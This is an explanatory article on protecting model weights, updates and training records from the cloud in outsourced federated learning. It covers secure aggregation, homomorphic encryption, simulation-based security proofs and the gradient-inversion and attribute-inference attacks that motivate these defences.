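# Keeping Model Weights and Training Records Hidden from the Cloud in Outsourced Federated Learning

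## Who does what when federated training is outsourced

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine learning model on all their data while each party keeps its own records. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the basic algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. A server sends the current model to many phones, and each phone trains it on the text or photos it holds and sends back only the changed model. Hospitals and companies now use the method too, usually in small groups. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) puts these "cross-silo" groups at 2 to 100 members, most of whom stay online from round to round. A "cross-device" system can have up to ten billion phones and sensors, any of which may drop out at any moment.

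The aim of federated training is a model about as good as the one the parties would get by pooling their data. In *Federated Machine Learning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) say that a method has $\delta$-accuracy loss if $|V_{FED} - V_{SUM}| < \delta$, where $V_{FED}$ is the accuracy of the federated model and $V_{SUM}$ is the accuracy of the pooled model.

Suppose five hospitals want to predict which patients will need readmission within a month. All five record the same features about different patients, so their tables have the same columns but different rows (the "horizontal" case). No hospital has enough patients to train the model alone, and none may send its records to the others. They agree to train together and rent a cloud server as an intermediary.

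Real federations look much like this. *Navigating real-world challenges* (Schoenpflug, Bagan Benavides and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the diagnostics company Roche, the University Hospital Zürich and ETH Zürich trained models on images of melanoma tissue. The server needed an open network port, which the hospital and company networks treated as a security risk, so the team rented an Amazon machine in Frankfurt. It had eight processor cores and no graphics card, since averaging takes little computation. The three institutions did the heavy computation on their own hardware, and the longest run took 25 days.

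### One round of federated averaging

The server starts a round with the current weights $w_t$, the list of numbers that define the model, and sends them to every hospital. Hospital $k$ has $n_k$ records. Starting from $w_t$, it takes some steps of gradient descent: it works out how the error on its own records would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. It sends the result $w_{t+1}^k$, its *update*, back to the server. The server averages the updates and gives each hospital a say in proportion to its records:

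$$w_{t+1} = \frac{n_1 w_{t+1}^1 + n_2 w_{t+1}^2 + \cdots + n_K w_{t+1}^K}{n},$$

where $K$ is the number of hospitals and $n$ is the number of records they hold between them.

For example, suppose one model weight is 0.50 and five hospitals hold 400, 200, 200, 100 and 100 records. After local training, they return 0.60, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.30. The sum weighted by record count is 240 + 80 + 110 + 70 + 30 = 530, and dividing by the total of 1,000 records gives a new weight of 0.53. The server sends the new weight to the hospitals, and the next round begins.

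If every hospital takes one step on all its records, the round reproduces one step of training on the pooled data. Hospital $k$ returns $w_t - \eta g_k$, where $g_k$ is its gradient and $\eta$ the step size. The average is $w_t - \eta \sum_k (n_k/n) g_k$, where the sum is the gradient over all the records. With several local steps the equality fails, but training needs fewer rounds, 10 to 100 times fewer in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues. It also matters that the hospitals start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged the weights. The averaged network beat both originals when they had started from the same random weights, but it performed badly when they had started from different ones.

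The formula uses only two sums, 530 and 1,000 in the example. The server therefore never needs to see any one participant's update, and a method that gives it only the sums does not reduce the accuracy of training. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) built their protocol on this observation in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*.

### The parties, and what "curious" means

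The hospitals are the *data owners*, or clients, and the rented server is the *evaluator*. In federated averaging the server only adds and divides, but in some schemes it also does the training. *Federated Coordinate Descent for Privacy-Preserving Multiparty Linear Regression* (Leng, Li and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach for linear regression, where the best-fitting weights depend on the records only through two sets of sums over all patients. One is the sum of each feature times the outcome, and the other is the sum of each pair of features multiplied together (the Gram matrix, $G = X^T X$). With one feature and no constant term, the weight is the total of $x \cdot y$ divided by the total of $x^2$. Each owner computes its own sums once, encrypts them and uploads them, and does no training.

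An evaluator with the key could decrypt each hospital's contribution before adding it up, so Leng and colleagues give the key to a second server, the *key holder*, which many papers call the cryptographic service provider or CSP. The key holder decrypts the totals. They assume that the two servers do not collude, and they state that collusion would expose the weights. The assumption has no mathematical guarantee, so when the hospitals choose whom to hire, they have to judge whether the two organisations would collude.

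A rented machine also raises the question of who controls it. In the melanoma study, Amazon owned the server, but it sat in a network segment run by Roche, one of the three clients.

Most schemes treat the cloud as *honest-but-curious*, also called semi-honest. Bonawitz and colleagues use this term for a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn as much as it can from the messages it receives. It returns the correct sum, but it also keeps every message and may run any calculation on them for as long as it likes. The term also covers an employee who reads the logs, or an intruder who copies the server's memory and changes nothing.

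A malicious server breaks the protocol. It might lie about which hospitals have dropped out or return a tampered model, which *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) aims to detect. Assuming an honest-but-curious server seems fair for a provider with a contract and a reputation, but much less so if someone else has taken over the machine. A proof that relies on this assumption gives no guarantee once the server cheats.

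### Four things to hide

| | In the five-hospital case | Does the cloud see it in plain federated averaging? |
|---|---|---|
| Records | the patients' rows | No, unless a hospital also rents its storage |
| Individual updates | one hospital's 0.60 | Yes, every round |
| Totals | the 530 | Yes, every round |
| Trained weights | the 0.53, and the final model | Yes, every round |

The exception in the first row occurs in practice. *Cloud Federated Learning for Dementia Care*, a trade summary of a British pilot with 670 cases from one memory clinic and 400 from another, describes hospital nodes that ran partly on rented Amazon machines. Patient data stayed inside the hospitals' networks or their private segments of the cloud. "Local" there referred to access control, and the records could still be on the provider's hardware.

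*Input privacy* means hiding records and individual updates from the cloud. Updates need hiding because even a small part of a locally trained model can be enough to reconstruct the data behind it, according to work that Liu and colleagues survey. *Output privacy* means hiding the totals and the trained weights. Anyone who has the regression totals can calculate the weights, and totals can also be sensitive in themselves. In *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for finding biological pathways in data, the server sees only covariance-like totals during training, but even these may reveal whether a particular sample was in the data.

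Owners have two reasons to keep the weights from the cloud. The simpler one is financial, since a provider that can read the weights has a copy of the product without having collected any of the data. Leng and colleagues call the weights "vital and valuable assets" of the data owners, and Liao and colleagues expect companies that train a model for commercial use to be unwilling to show it to the server. Public bodies have a financial stake too. The National Cancer Institute's *Federated Learning* page describes a network of American cancer centers whose work should eventually bring in enough revenue to sustain it.

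The other reason is that weights carry traces of the records. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) compared, for each patient, 100 models trained with that patient's earlier records and 100 trained without them. The two groups' predictions differed significantly for a substantial share of the patients' later records, which no model had seen, and for a larger share of the earlier records. So a patient's presence in the training data measurably affected the models' predictions, though such an effect falls far short of revealing the records themselves.

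*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) presents a method that, given only a language model's weights, picks texts from a large corpus to stand in for the unknown fine-tuning data. Models trained on the chosen texts sometimes come close to the original, but the method does not recover the fine-tuning texts themselves. A regression with ten weights fitted to thousands of patients can hold far less information about its training data than a large network.

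Letting the cloud read a model may also have legal consequences. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) cites Veale, Binns and Edwards, who argued that a model could itself count as personal data if an attacker can recover training data from it. On that view, hospitals that let the cloud read such a model may be handing over personal data.

None of this hides the weights from the other hospitals. Yang and colleagues note that in the usual horizontal scheme, every participant ends up with the whole model.

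### Three basic tools

All three tools work on whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. In the examples the limit is 100, so 142 becomes 42 and −27 becomes 73. Hospital A holds 12, hospital B holds 30, and the server should obtain their sum, 42.

A *mask* is a random number that hides a value and later cancels. A and B privately agree on a random number between 0 and 99, say 57. A adds it and B subtracts it:

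$$(12 + 57) + (30 - 57) \equiv 69 + 73 = 142 \equiv 42 \pmod{100}.$$

The server receives 69 and 73. It can infer nothing about A's value from 69 alone, because each possible value matches exactly one mask that gives 69, and all masks are equally likely. In the simplest protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of participants shares such a mask, so five hospitals need ten masks. Each hospital adds or subtracts the four masks it shares with the others before sending its value. If the server obtains C's secrets, the masks that A shares with B, D and E still hide A's value.

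The drawback is that if one hospital drops out, its partners' masks no longer cancel, and the sum is unusable until someone corrects it.

Model weights are fractions, so the owners first clip, scale and round them to whole numbers. This step is also needed for security because, as Liu and colleagues stress, a mask gives perfect secrecy only in wrap-around arithmetic, not when a random decimal is added to an ordinary decimal number. They also distinguish masks from the noise of differential privacy, which stays in the result and makes it slightly wrong. Values can also be masked by multiplication, but only if they are not zero, since zero times any mask is still zero.

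*Secret sharing* splits a value into pieces that look random. A draws 88 at random, sends it to one server, and sends 24 to another, because 88 + 24 = 112 ≡ 12. B splits 30 into 95 and 35 in the same way. Each server adds the shares it holds, and the two results combine:

$$(88 + 95) + (24 + 35) \equiv 83 + 59 = 142 \equiv 42 \pmod{100}.$$

Neither server can learn 12 or 30 unless the two combine their shares. A share is a masked value whose mask has gone to somebody else. In Adi Shamir's variant, an owner splits the secret into $n$ shares so that any $t$ of them rebuild it and fewer than $t$ reveal nothing, which helps when a participant drops out.

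*Additive homomorphic encryption* lets a server add numbers it cannot read. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, and only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt. The usual choice in federated learning is the cryptosystem that Pascal Paillier published in 1999. The key holder picks two large primes and publishes their product $N$. In the common form of the scheme, an owner encrypts $m$ by drawing a fresh random $r$ and computing $E(m) = (1+N)^m r^N \bmod N^2$. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the exponents:

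$$E(m_1)\cdot E(m_2) = (1+N)^{m_1+m_2}(r_1 r_2)^N \bmod N^2,$$

which is a valid encryption of $m_1 + m_2$. For the same reason, raising $E(m)$ to a known power $a$ gives an encryption of $a \cdot m$.

Multiplying two Paillier ciphertexts adds the numbers they encrypt, as a toy key shows. With primes 3 and 5, $N$ is 15 and ciphertexts are reduced modulo $N^2 = 225$. One encryption of 2 is 158 (with $r = 2$), and one encryption of 3 is 28 (with $r = 7$). Their product is 4,424, which is 149 modulo 225, and 149 decrypts to 5. Raising a ciphertext to a power multiplies the encrypted number by the exponent. The cube of 158 is 62 modulo 225, which decrypts to 6, three times 2. The random $r$ gives the same number many different ciphertexts, so nobody can find a secret by encrypting guesses and comparing.

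Real keys are hundreds of digits long because anyone who can factor $N$ can decrypt. Leng and colleagues used 1,024-bit keys in their experiments, which is short by present standards. They multiplied each value by a million to turn it into a whole number, and used the upper half of the range for negative values.

Averaging needs only addition, which Paillier's scheme can perform on encrypted numbers. The scheme cannot multiply two encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Fully homomorphic encryption can do both, but it takes much more computation.

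The secret key can decrypt A's 12 as well as the sum, 42. So the hospitals send their ciphertexts to the evaluator, which multiplies them together and sends only the product to the key holder.

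## Stating what each party may learn

Anyone designing or judging an outsourced scheme should first write down what each party may know once training ends. For five hospitals that hide their updates with pairwise masks, this *leakage statement* could read: "In each round the cloud learns the weighted sum of the updates, the total number of records and which hospitals answered. Each hospital learns the new weights. Nobody learns anything more, provided at least two hospitals stay out of any coalition." A promise such as "the server cannot recover patient data" is too vague to check, because it doesn't specify who might help the server or what the server could learn short of full recovery.

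### A test for "nothing more"

Cryptographers have a precise test for the last sentence of that statement. A party's *view* is everything it holds when the protocol ends: its own input, the random numbers it drew and every message it received. The protocol is secure against a semi-honest party if some efficient program, the *simulator*, can imitate that view from the party's input and permitted output alone. In the notation of Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, stretched from two parties to any number, the condition for party $i$ is

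$$S_i\big(x_i,\, f_i(x)\big) \;\approx\; \mathrm{view}_i(x),$$

where $x$ stands for everybody's inputs, $f_i(x)$ is the output that party $i$ may have, and $\approx$ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage. A party that could have produced its view at home learned nothing extra from the messages.

In the earlier masking example, hospitals A and B hide 12 and 30 with the mask 57. The server receives 69 and 73 and may learn only their sum modulo 100, which is 42. A simulator given only 42 draws a random number $u$ from 0 to 99 and prints $u$ and $42 - u$ modulo 100. If it draws 69, it prints 69 and 73, and if it draws 5, it prints 5 and 37. The real protocol and the simulator both produce each of the hundred pairs that add up to 42 modulo 100 with probability 1/100, so the simulator perfectly imitates what the server receives.

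Suppose the hospitals instead draw the mask from 0 to 9. A's message then lies between 12 and 21. If A held 30 and B held 12, the sum would still be 42, but A's message would lie between 30 and 39. The simulator receives only 42 in both cases, so it has no way to determine which range to reproduce. A reviewer can test any scheme the same way, by picking two sets of inputs with the same permitted output and comparing what the cloud would see. If an efficient test can detect a difference, the security claim is false.

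For encrypted messages, the simulator encrypts zeros and relies on nobody being able to distinguish the results from the real ciphertexts. This works only if the encryption is randomised. Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, list deterministic encryption and hashing among the common errors in published protocols. A hospital that uploads hashed birth dates hides very little, since 110 years contain only about 40,000 days and the cloud can hash them all and look for matches.

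They also warn against proofs that rule out only one specific bad outcome. If A's values in two rounds are 12 and 15 and it adds the same mask, 57, to both, the server receives 69 and 72. The server cannot recover either value, so a proof of "no recovery" would succeed, but it still learns that A's value rose by 3.

The test must be stricter when the result contains deliberate random noise. Suppose a key holder draws the noise 7, so the owners receive 537 instead of 530. The key holder's view alone is a random number, which is easy to imitate, but anyone who has both the 7 and the 537 can compute the exact total. Lindell's full definition therefore compares each view *together with* all the parties' outputs. For a function without randomness, such as an exact sum, it is enough to imitate each view separately and check that the results are correct.

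### What the proof leaves out

The simulator receives the permitted output, so the proof does not cover what that output reveals. Lindell (2021), in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, gives the example of two people who securely compute their average salary, after which each can work out the other's salary. The hospitals have the same problem, even though the proof is correct, if only A and B take part and both receive the 42, because A can subtract its own 12 to get B's 30.

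If the statement lists every hospital's update among the things the cloud may learn, even plain federated averaging can be proved secure, because the simulator only has to copy out the updates it was given. A reader therefore cannot tell what "provably secure" means for a protocol without reading the statement that the proof refers to.

Training also runs for many rounds, and every total that the cloud can read counts as a permitted output. After 100 rounds of secure aggregation, the cloud has 100 sums. Stating that it "learns only the final model" would be wrong, because the earlier models generally can't be calculated from the last one. Revealing intermediate results is sometimes harmless. In a decision-tree protocol that Lindell and Pinkas describe, two parties open each node as soon as they have computed it, which reveals nothing extra because the node is part of the finished tree.

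### Two kinds of privacy, four designs

Input privacy, which protects updates and records, does not imply output privacy, which protects totals and weights, or vice versa. Secure aggregation hides each update but shows the cloud the sum. Conversely, if four of five hospitals sent their updates unencrypted and the fifth encrypted its own, the cloud could not compute the total but would see four updates.

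Here, as in Liao and colleagues' work, "output privacy" means hiding the model from the server. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, a post by NIST and its British partners, uses the term to mean that the finished model does not reveal its training data to whoever holds it. A model trained with differential-privacy noise but stored in plain view of the cloud could have output privacy in NIST's sense but would lack it in the sense used here. If the cloud never sees the model but the hospitals later publish it, the model could be hidden from the server and still reveal its training data to readers. *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, says that a complete system must combine input privacy with output privacy in NIST's sense.

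The table shows what each party can read if it acts alone. Under "a key the owners hold", the owners encrypt their updates and the cloud returns an encrypted sum. Under "encrypted training", the servers compute on ciphertexts or secret shares from start to finish.

| Design | Party | Individual updates | Totals or weights during training | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated averaging | Cloud | All | Yes | Yes |
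| | Owner | Its own | Yes | Yes |
| Secure aggregation | Cloud | None | Yes | Yes |
| | Owner | Its own | Yes | Yes |
| Aggregation under a key the owners hold | Cloud | None | No | No |
| | Owner | Its own | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypted training | Cloud | None | No | No |
| | Owner | None, or its own | No | Only if the protocol opens them to owners |
| | Key holder, if any | None | Only if it decrypts totals without a mask on them | Only if it decrypts them |

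The owner's rows also affect whether the model stays hidden from the cloud. A hospital has to run the current model on its own patients to decide which way to move each weight, and ordinary local training requires the weights in readable form. So in the first three designs every owner has the model in every round, and any owner can give it to the cloud. The risk grows with the number of owners. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking the weights during the project, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five owners and about 64% with fifty.

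The weights can also reach the cloud provider without collusion. Some hospitals run their training nodes on machines rented from the same provider that does the aggregation, so the weights sit in that provider's memory.

The published proofs are consistent with this because they exclude the case. Liao and colleagues prove that the server's view, which leaves out the clients, hides the model. The theorem as printed gives the simulator the owners' local models as inputs. A simulator with those inputs could run the protocol itself, so the assurance comes not from the theorem's wording but from the proof, which replaces the key material in the ciphertexts with dummy values.

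The damage one disloyal client can do depends on how the decryption keys are distributed. In *Federated Learning: An approach with Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption*, Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025) have a trusted authority give every client the same key, and they assume that no client colludes with the server. If one did, the server, which holds every client's encrypted update, could use that client's key to read all the updates as well as the weights.

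The weights can also be hidden from the owners. In *FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025), pairs of clients train together on secret shares of the model and of their data, and neither partner sees the model. The scheme relies on partners not knowing each other's identity, because two who found each other could pool their shares and rebuild the model and each other's records. One trusted server pairs the clients and relays their messages. The anonymity may hold up among thousands of phones, but in a federation of five hospitals, each has only four possible partners and could contact them all.

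### Coalitions

Semi-honest parties can follow the protocol faithfully and still collude by sharing what they saw. Lindell and Pinkas show this with a sum passed around a ring. Suppose the five hospitals, A to E, add their weighted updates (240, 80, 110, 70 and 30) modulo 1,000. A draws a secret number, 615, and passes 855 to B. B adds its 80 and passes on 935, C passes on 45, D passes on 115, and E returns 145 to A, which subtracts 615 and announces 530. No single hospital learns anything but the total. But if B and D collude, they can subtract the 935 that B sent from the 45 that D received and get 110 modulo 1,000, which is C's update. From the total and their own inputs, they should have learned only that the updates of A, C and E add up to 380.

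A proof covers a coalition only if it shows that the members' combined views can be simulated from their combined inputs and permitted outputs. Three coalitions are worth checking in every outsourced scheme.

**The evaluator and the key holder together** can read every hospital's contribution, the totals and the weights. If the evaluator archives the ciphertexts and the key holder keeps the key, the two can still collude years after training, perhaps after a merger. A contract should specify when the key holder destroys the key.

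If the server colludes with every owner except A, the coalition can work out A's update. B, C, D and E contribute 290 of the total of 530, so A's share is 240. They hold 600 of the 1,000 records, so A has 400, and its update was 240/400 = 0.60. Cryptography cannot prevent this, because the coalition is entitled to the total and to its own inputs. That is why Emmaka and Tran (2025), in *One-Shot Secure Aggregation*, claim protection against the server and at most $N-2$ of the $N$ clients. If only C, D and E join the server, they learn that A's and B's shares sum to 320, but not how much each contributed. The paper compares this with a threshold scheme, which withstands the server and at most $t-1$ clients, where $t$ is the number of clients needed to decrypt. With five hospitals and $t = 3$, the threshold scheme withstands the server and at most two hospitals.

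**One provider behind both servers.** Many designs split a secret between two servers that are assumed not to collude. A's 12 might go out as the shares 88 and 24. If two companies run the servers but both rent from the same cloud, the provider may be able to read both memories and add the shares. The companies haven't colluded and the proof is still valid, but it assumes two separate parties, and in practice there is only one. The servers therefore need separate hosting, administrators and subcontractors, and ideally no single court should be able to order disclosure from both. An Estonian study that linked students' education and tax records gave one server each to the state information authority, the Ministry of Finance and the company Cybernetica.

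### What the statement usually omits

Clients often send their sample counts unencrypted. In the system of Correia and colleagues, each client sends the number of its training records alongside its encrypted update, and after each round it also sends the model's accuracy and loss on its test data. The cloud could then see that hospital D has 100 patients and that the model does badly on them, even though it cannot read the weights. If the count goes from 100 to 101 between rounds, one patient has joined. In principle, hospitals can easily hide their counts if each one multiplies its update by its count and encrypts both the product and the count, so that the cloud handles only the two encrypted sums.

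The cloud also learns who took part, since it routes the messages. Liao and colleagues' server keeps a list of the clients that answered at each step, which it needs to handle dropouts. If hospitals join only in weeks when they have treated a case of a rare disease, the list shows when each one had a case. The cloud can also use the list to see which totals differ by one hospital.

Running time and the number of iterations can also depend on the data. Lindell and Pinkas describe two parties who check whether their secret numbers are equal by comparing one bit at a time, starting from the most significant, and stopping at the first difference. If one holds 200 (11001000 in binary) and the other 203 (11001011), they stop after the seventh comparison. They had agreed to learn only whether the numbers match, but the holder of 200 now knows that the other number is 202 or 203. Training that runs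 until convergence has the same problem, because the number of rounds can depend on the data. The owners can fix the number of rounds beforehand or include the round count in the statement of what each party may learn. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini put timing and traffic analysis out of scope.

Revealing comparison results can leak information, depending on who sees them. Tree training compares candidate splits, many neural networks check the sign of each intermediate value, and some protocols reveal these results to save time. Lindell and Pinkas describe a protocol for finding the median of two private lists. Each side finds the median of its own list, the two sides compare these medians securely, and each discards the half of its list that cannot contain the joint median. They repeat this until one number is left. Both sides may see every comparison result, because each could work it out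 from its own list and the final median. A cloud that must not learn the median cannot do this, so each result gives it new information.

### Questions for a reviewer

- Would the owners accept the arrangement if an incorruptible outsider collected all the inputs, did the calculation and handed each party exactly what the statement allows? Lindell's 2021 article recommends this thought experiment to people who build systems and do not know the cryptography. If they would object, a better protocol will not help.
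- Does the statement cover every round, or only the end of training?
- What does the simulator receive? It should get the party's input, its permitted output and any leakage that the statement admits.
- Which coalitions does the theorem cover, and which has the threat model assumed away? "No collusion between server and clients" is often one line in a list.
- Who holds a decryption key, in how many copies, and until when?
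- Who hosts each server, and does any owner train on the aggregating provider's machines?
- What travels unencrypted, and do message sizes, running time or the number of rounds change with the data?
- How few owners may take part before the protocol refuses to release a total?

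## Hiding each owner's update from the server

In plain federated averaging, the cloud server can read every hospital's update in every round, and this alone can end a project. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens et al., 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information, which an attacker could extract with some effort, and the pilot went no further. How much the server can extract depends on the model and on how the hospitals train it.

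### From an update back to the records

*Gradient inversion* recovers training records from the update they produced. For some models this takes a single division. In the first layer of a simple neural network, each neuron multiplies every feature by a weight and adds a constant (the bias). If the result is positive, the neuron is active and passes it on. When the network trains on one patient with features $x$, the gradient for an active neuron's weights is $c\,x$ and the gradient for its bias is $c$, where $c$ measures how strongly the error responds to that neuron's output. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $x$ exactly for any nonzero $c$.

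Suppose the features are age and systolic blood pressure. A patient aged 70 with a pressure of 150 might produce gradients of −1.4 and −3.0 for the weights and −0.02 for the bias. The server divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient and gets 70 and 150. If a second patient, aged 50 with a pressure of 120, adds gradients of 0.5, 1.2 and 0.01, the server receives only the totals, −0.9, −1.8 and −0.01. Division now gives an age of 90 and a pressure of 180, which are plausible values but match neither patient.

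Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, separate such mixtures one record at a time. In a wide layer, some neurons respond to only one record in the batch, and the server recovers that record by division. It then runs the record through its own copy of the model, works out what the record added to every other gradient, and subtracts that contribution. Subtracting the 70-year-old's contribution from the totals above leaves 0.5, 1.2 and 0.01, and dividing the first two by the third gives 50 and 120. Each subtraction can leave further neurons with a single record. To avoid mistaking a mixture for a single record, the server tries every possible outcome label and checks whether one of them reproduces the bias gradients it received, a check that a mixture fails.

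The server in this attack follows the protocol unchanged. With 1,000 neurons and random starting weights, it recovered 99.7% of the photographs in ImageNet batches of 64, 94.7% in batches of 128 and 17.5% in batches of 256. For smartphone motion-sensor data, which is a table of numbers like hospital records, the figures were 100%, 47.5% and 11.5%. It recovered far fewer handwritten digits, 48.4% in batches of 64 and 1.7% in batches of 128. The server recovered unusual records first, because they activate neurons that few other records activate. In a hospital, these could well be the records of patients with rare conditions.

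The attack requires a first layer that connects every feature to every neuron, which is common in networks for tabular data and rare in modern image models. The server must also receive the gradient of a single step. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave training with several local steps to future work.

For other networks, the server can start from a random image, compute the gradient that image would produce, and adjust the image until the gradient resembles the one it received. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tested such attacks on small images and scored the results with LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical images. They treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. For a client with four images, the score was 0.02 after one local step, 0.15 after four and 0.25 after eight. Hospital A, with 400 records in batches of 32, takes 13 steps in one pass through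 its data. The attacks also became less effective as training went on, and against one network they stopped working after about 15 of 100 rounds. In one experiment, rounding the gradients to two bits prevented the attacks and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%.

Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker easier conditions, with one image per update and the correct label, and attacked five modern networks trained on ImageNet. Only one, Swin-T, yielded a partly recognisable picture. They excluded attackers who have a generative model of similar images, and say their conclusions may not apply to tabular models like the Swedish one.

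An attacker with such a generator does better. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, attacked vision transformers whose owners trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA), so each update contained far fewer numbers and should have revealed less. Their server used a generator to keep its guesses realistic and specified extra trainable layers that record where each patch of an image belongs. With one image per update, these layers raised the similarity score (PSNR, in decibels, where higher is closer) from 15.8 to 25.9, and with four images from 12.1 to 21.0. When clients took two to eight local steps on 16 images, the score stayed between 13 and 14. Badiya and colleagues class this server as honest-but-curious because it announces the extra layers and then follows the protocol. Hospitals can prevent the server from adding such layers by specifying the architecture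 themselves.

Attacks that recover text from gradients have improved quickly. The gradient of a language model's attention weights is a combination of the vectors that represent the words in the batch, so a server can test which words fit. An attack called DAGER does this for up to 128 sentences, according to *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), but fails once the number of word pieces approaches the width of the model's internal vectors. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) found in *TIGER* that DAGER also recovered nothing when they added even a little noise to the gradients. Their attack adjusts its guesses gradually instead of accepting or rejecting whole words. It still scored above 70% for word overlap with noise of standard deviation 0.001, on passages of 16 word pieces. On models that read a whole passage at once, it reached 60% with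 batches of 16 passages. The model's accuracy held up until the noise was about ten times larger than the most they tested their attack against, so a defender could have added more.

That noise would have seemed a good defence if it had been tested only against DAGER. A curious server can keep every update it receives and attack them again when a better method appears, so the failure of current attacks on images is weak evidence of safety for records that must stay private for decades.

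### Inferring a single attribute

In *attribute inference*, the server already has most of a patient's record, including the outcome, and uses the updates to work out a single missing field, such as smoking status. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024) showed that regression is vulnerable to this even when gradient matching fails. In the paper's attack, the server first estimates the model that the hospital would have obtained by training alone.

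For linear regression, the server can work out a hospital's own best-fit weights exactly from the weights the hospital returns. If the hospital trains on all its records at each step, every round moves the weights towards that best fit by a fixed rule. Suppose the model has one weight. Hospital A receives 0.50 and returns 0.60, and in the next round it receives 0.53 and returns 0.62. The weight moved by 0.10 the first time and by 0.09 from a starting point 0.03 higher, so the movement shrinks by a third of any increase in the starting point. It reaches zero at 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80, the weight that best fits hospital A's patients. With $d$ weights, the server needs $d+1$ such exchanges. Taking many local steps doesn't prevent this if each step uses all the records, but small random batches make the estimate less exact.

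The server then tries each possible value of the missing field and keeps the one that fits the known outcome better. If hospital A's own model predicts yearly costs of 10,000 dollars for a certain patient as a non-smoker and 30,000 as a smoker, and the patient's costs were 29,000, the server infers that the patient smokes. For a yes-or-no field, Diana and colleagues prove that the share of correct guesses is at least

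$$1 - \frac{4E}{\theta_s^2},$$

where $E$ is the model's mean squared error on the hospital's records and $\theta_s$ is the weight on the missing field. With a typical error of 4,000 dollars and a smoking weight of 20,000, the server is right for at least 84% of patients.

They also tested small neural networks, where the passive server simply used the last model that the client had returned:

| Share of correct guesses | Smoking, from medical charges | Gender, from incomes in Louisiana | Gender, from incomes across the US |
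|---|---|---|---|
| Curious server, matching gradients | 87% | 60% | 55% |
| Curious server, using the client's model | 96% | 75% | 56% |
| Malicious server, 50 extra rounds | 97% | 94% | 78% |

Most people in the medical data do not smoke, so always guessing "non-smoker" would score well there. The Louisiana results are more informative, since a random guess of gender is right about half the time. Clients with few records were easier to attack because their models fit those records more closely. Five passes through the local data made gradient matching no better than guessing but hardly affected the attack that used the client's model. So the hospitals can't rely on more local training for protection, and the server should not see individual updates at all.

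### Two masks and a threshold

Pairwise masking needs a random number that two owners know and the server does not. The owners can agree on one using Diffie–Hellman key agreement, even if the server reads every message they exchange. Everyone knows a prime, say 23, and a base, say 5. Hospital A draws the secret 7 and publishes $5^7 \bmod 23 = 17$. Hospital B draws the secret 3 and publishes $5^3 \bmod 23 = 10$. A then computes $10^7 \bmod 23 = 14$, and B computes $17^3 \bmod 23 = 14$. The server sees 17 and 10, but when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, it cannot feasibly compute the shared number from the published ones. A and B feed the shared number into a generator that produces one random-looking mask for every weight in the model, with fresh masks in each round.

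The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues adds a second mask that each owner draws alone. Owner $u$ uploads

$$y_u = x_u + b_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{uv} - \sum_{v<u} s_{uv} \pmod R,$$

where $x_u$ is its update (weighted by its record count), $b_u$ its *self-mask*, $s_{uv}$ the mask it shares with owner $v$, and $R$ the point at which the arithmetic wraps around. The pairwise masks cancel in the sum, but the self-masks do not, so the server needs help to remove them. A training round runs as follows:

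1. Every owner publishes a public key through the server and keeps the private key.
2. Every owner splits its private key and the seed of its self-mask into shares with Shamir's scheme and sends one share of each to every other owner. The shares travel through the server in encrypted form.
3. Every owner uploads its masked update.
4. The server announces whose updates arrived, and the owners confirm that they have all received the same list.
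5. For each owner on the list, the others send the server their shares of the *self-mask*. For each owner that dropped out, they send their shares of the *private key*, which lets the server recompute the pairwise masks that the missing owner would have cancelled.

The owners never release both secrets of the same owner. *SoK* (2026), a survey of cryptographic training combined with differential privacy, likewise states that the server may ask for only one of the two masks per client.

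Shamir's scheme lets the survivors do this without the missing owner. To let any two of three owners rebuild A's self-mask of 35, A draws a random slope, 29, and takes points on a line that starts at 35, modulo the prime 101. At positions 1, 2 and 3 the line has the values 64, 93 and 21. A keeps the 64, B gets the 93 and C gets the 21. From 64 and 93, anyone can compute the slope, 29, and the starting value, 35. The 93 alone is consistent with every possible starting value.

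### Three owners, one dropout

Hospitals A, B and C hold updates of 12, 30 and 25, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. The pairwise masks are 57 for A and B, 21 for A and C, and 64 for B and C. The self-masks for A, B and C are 35, 48 and 83.

| | Value | Self-mask | Pairwise masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +35 | +57 +21 | 25 |
| B | 30 | +48 | −57 +64 | 85 |
| C | 25 | +83 | −21 −64 | 23 |

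If everybody uploads, the server adds 25, 85 and 23 modulo 100 and gets 33. The owners then release the self-masks, which add up to 66, and 33 − 66 modulo 100 is 67, the correct sum of 12, 30 and 25.

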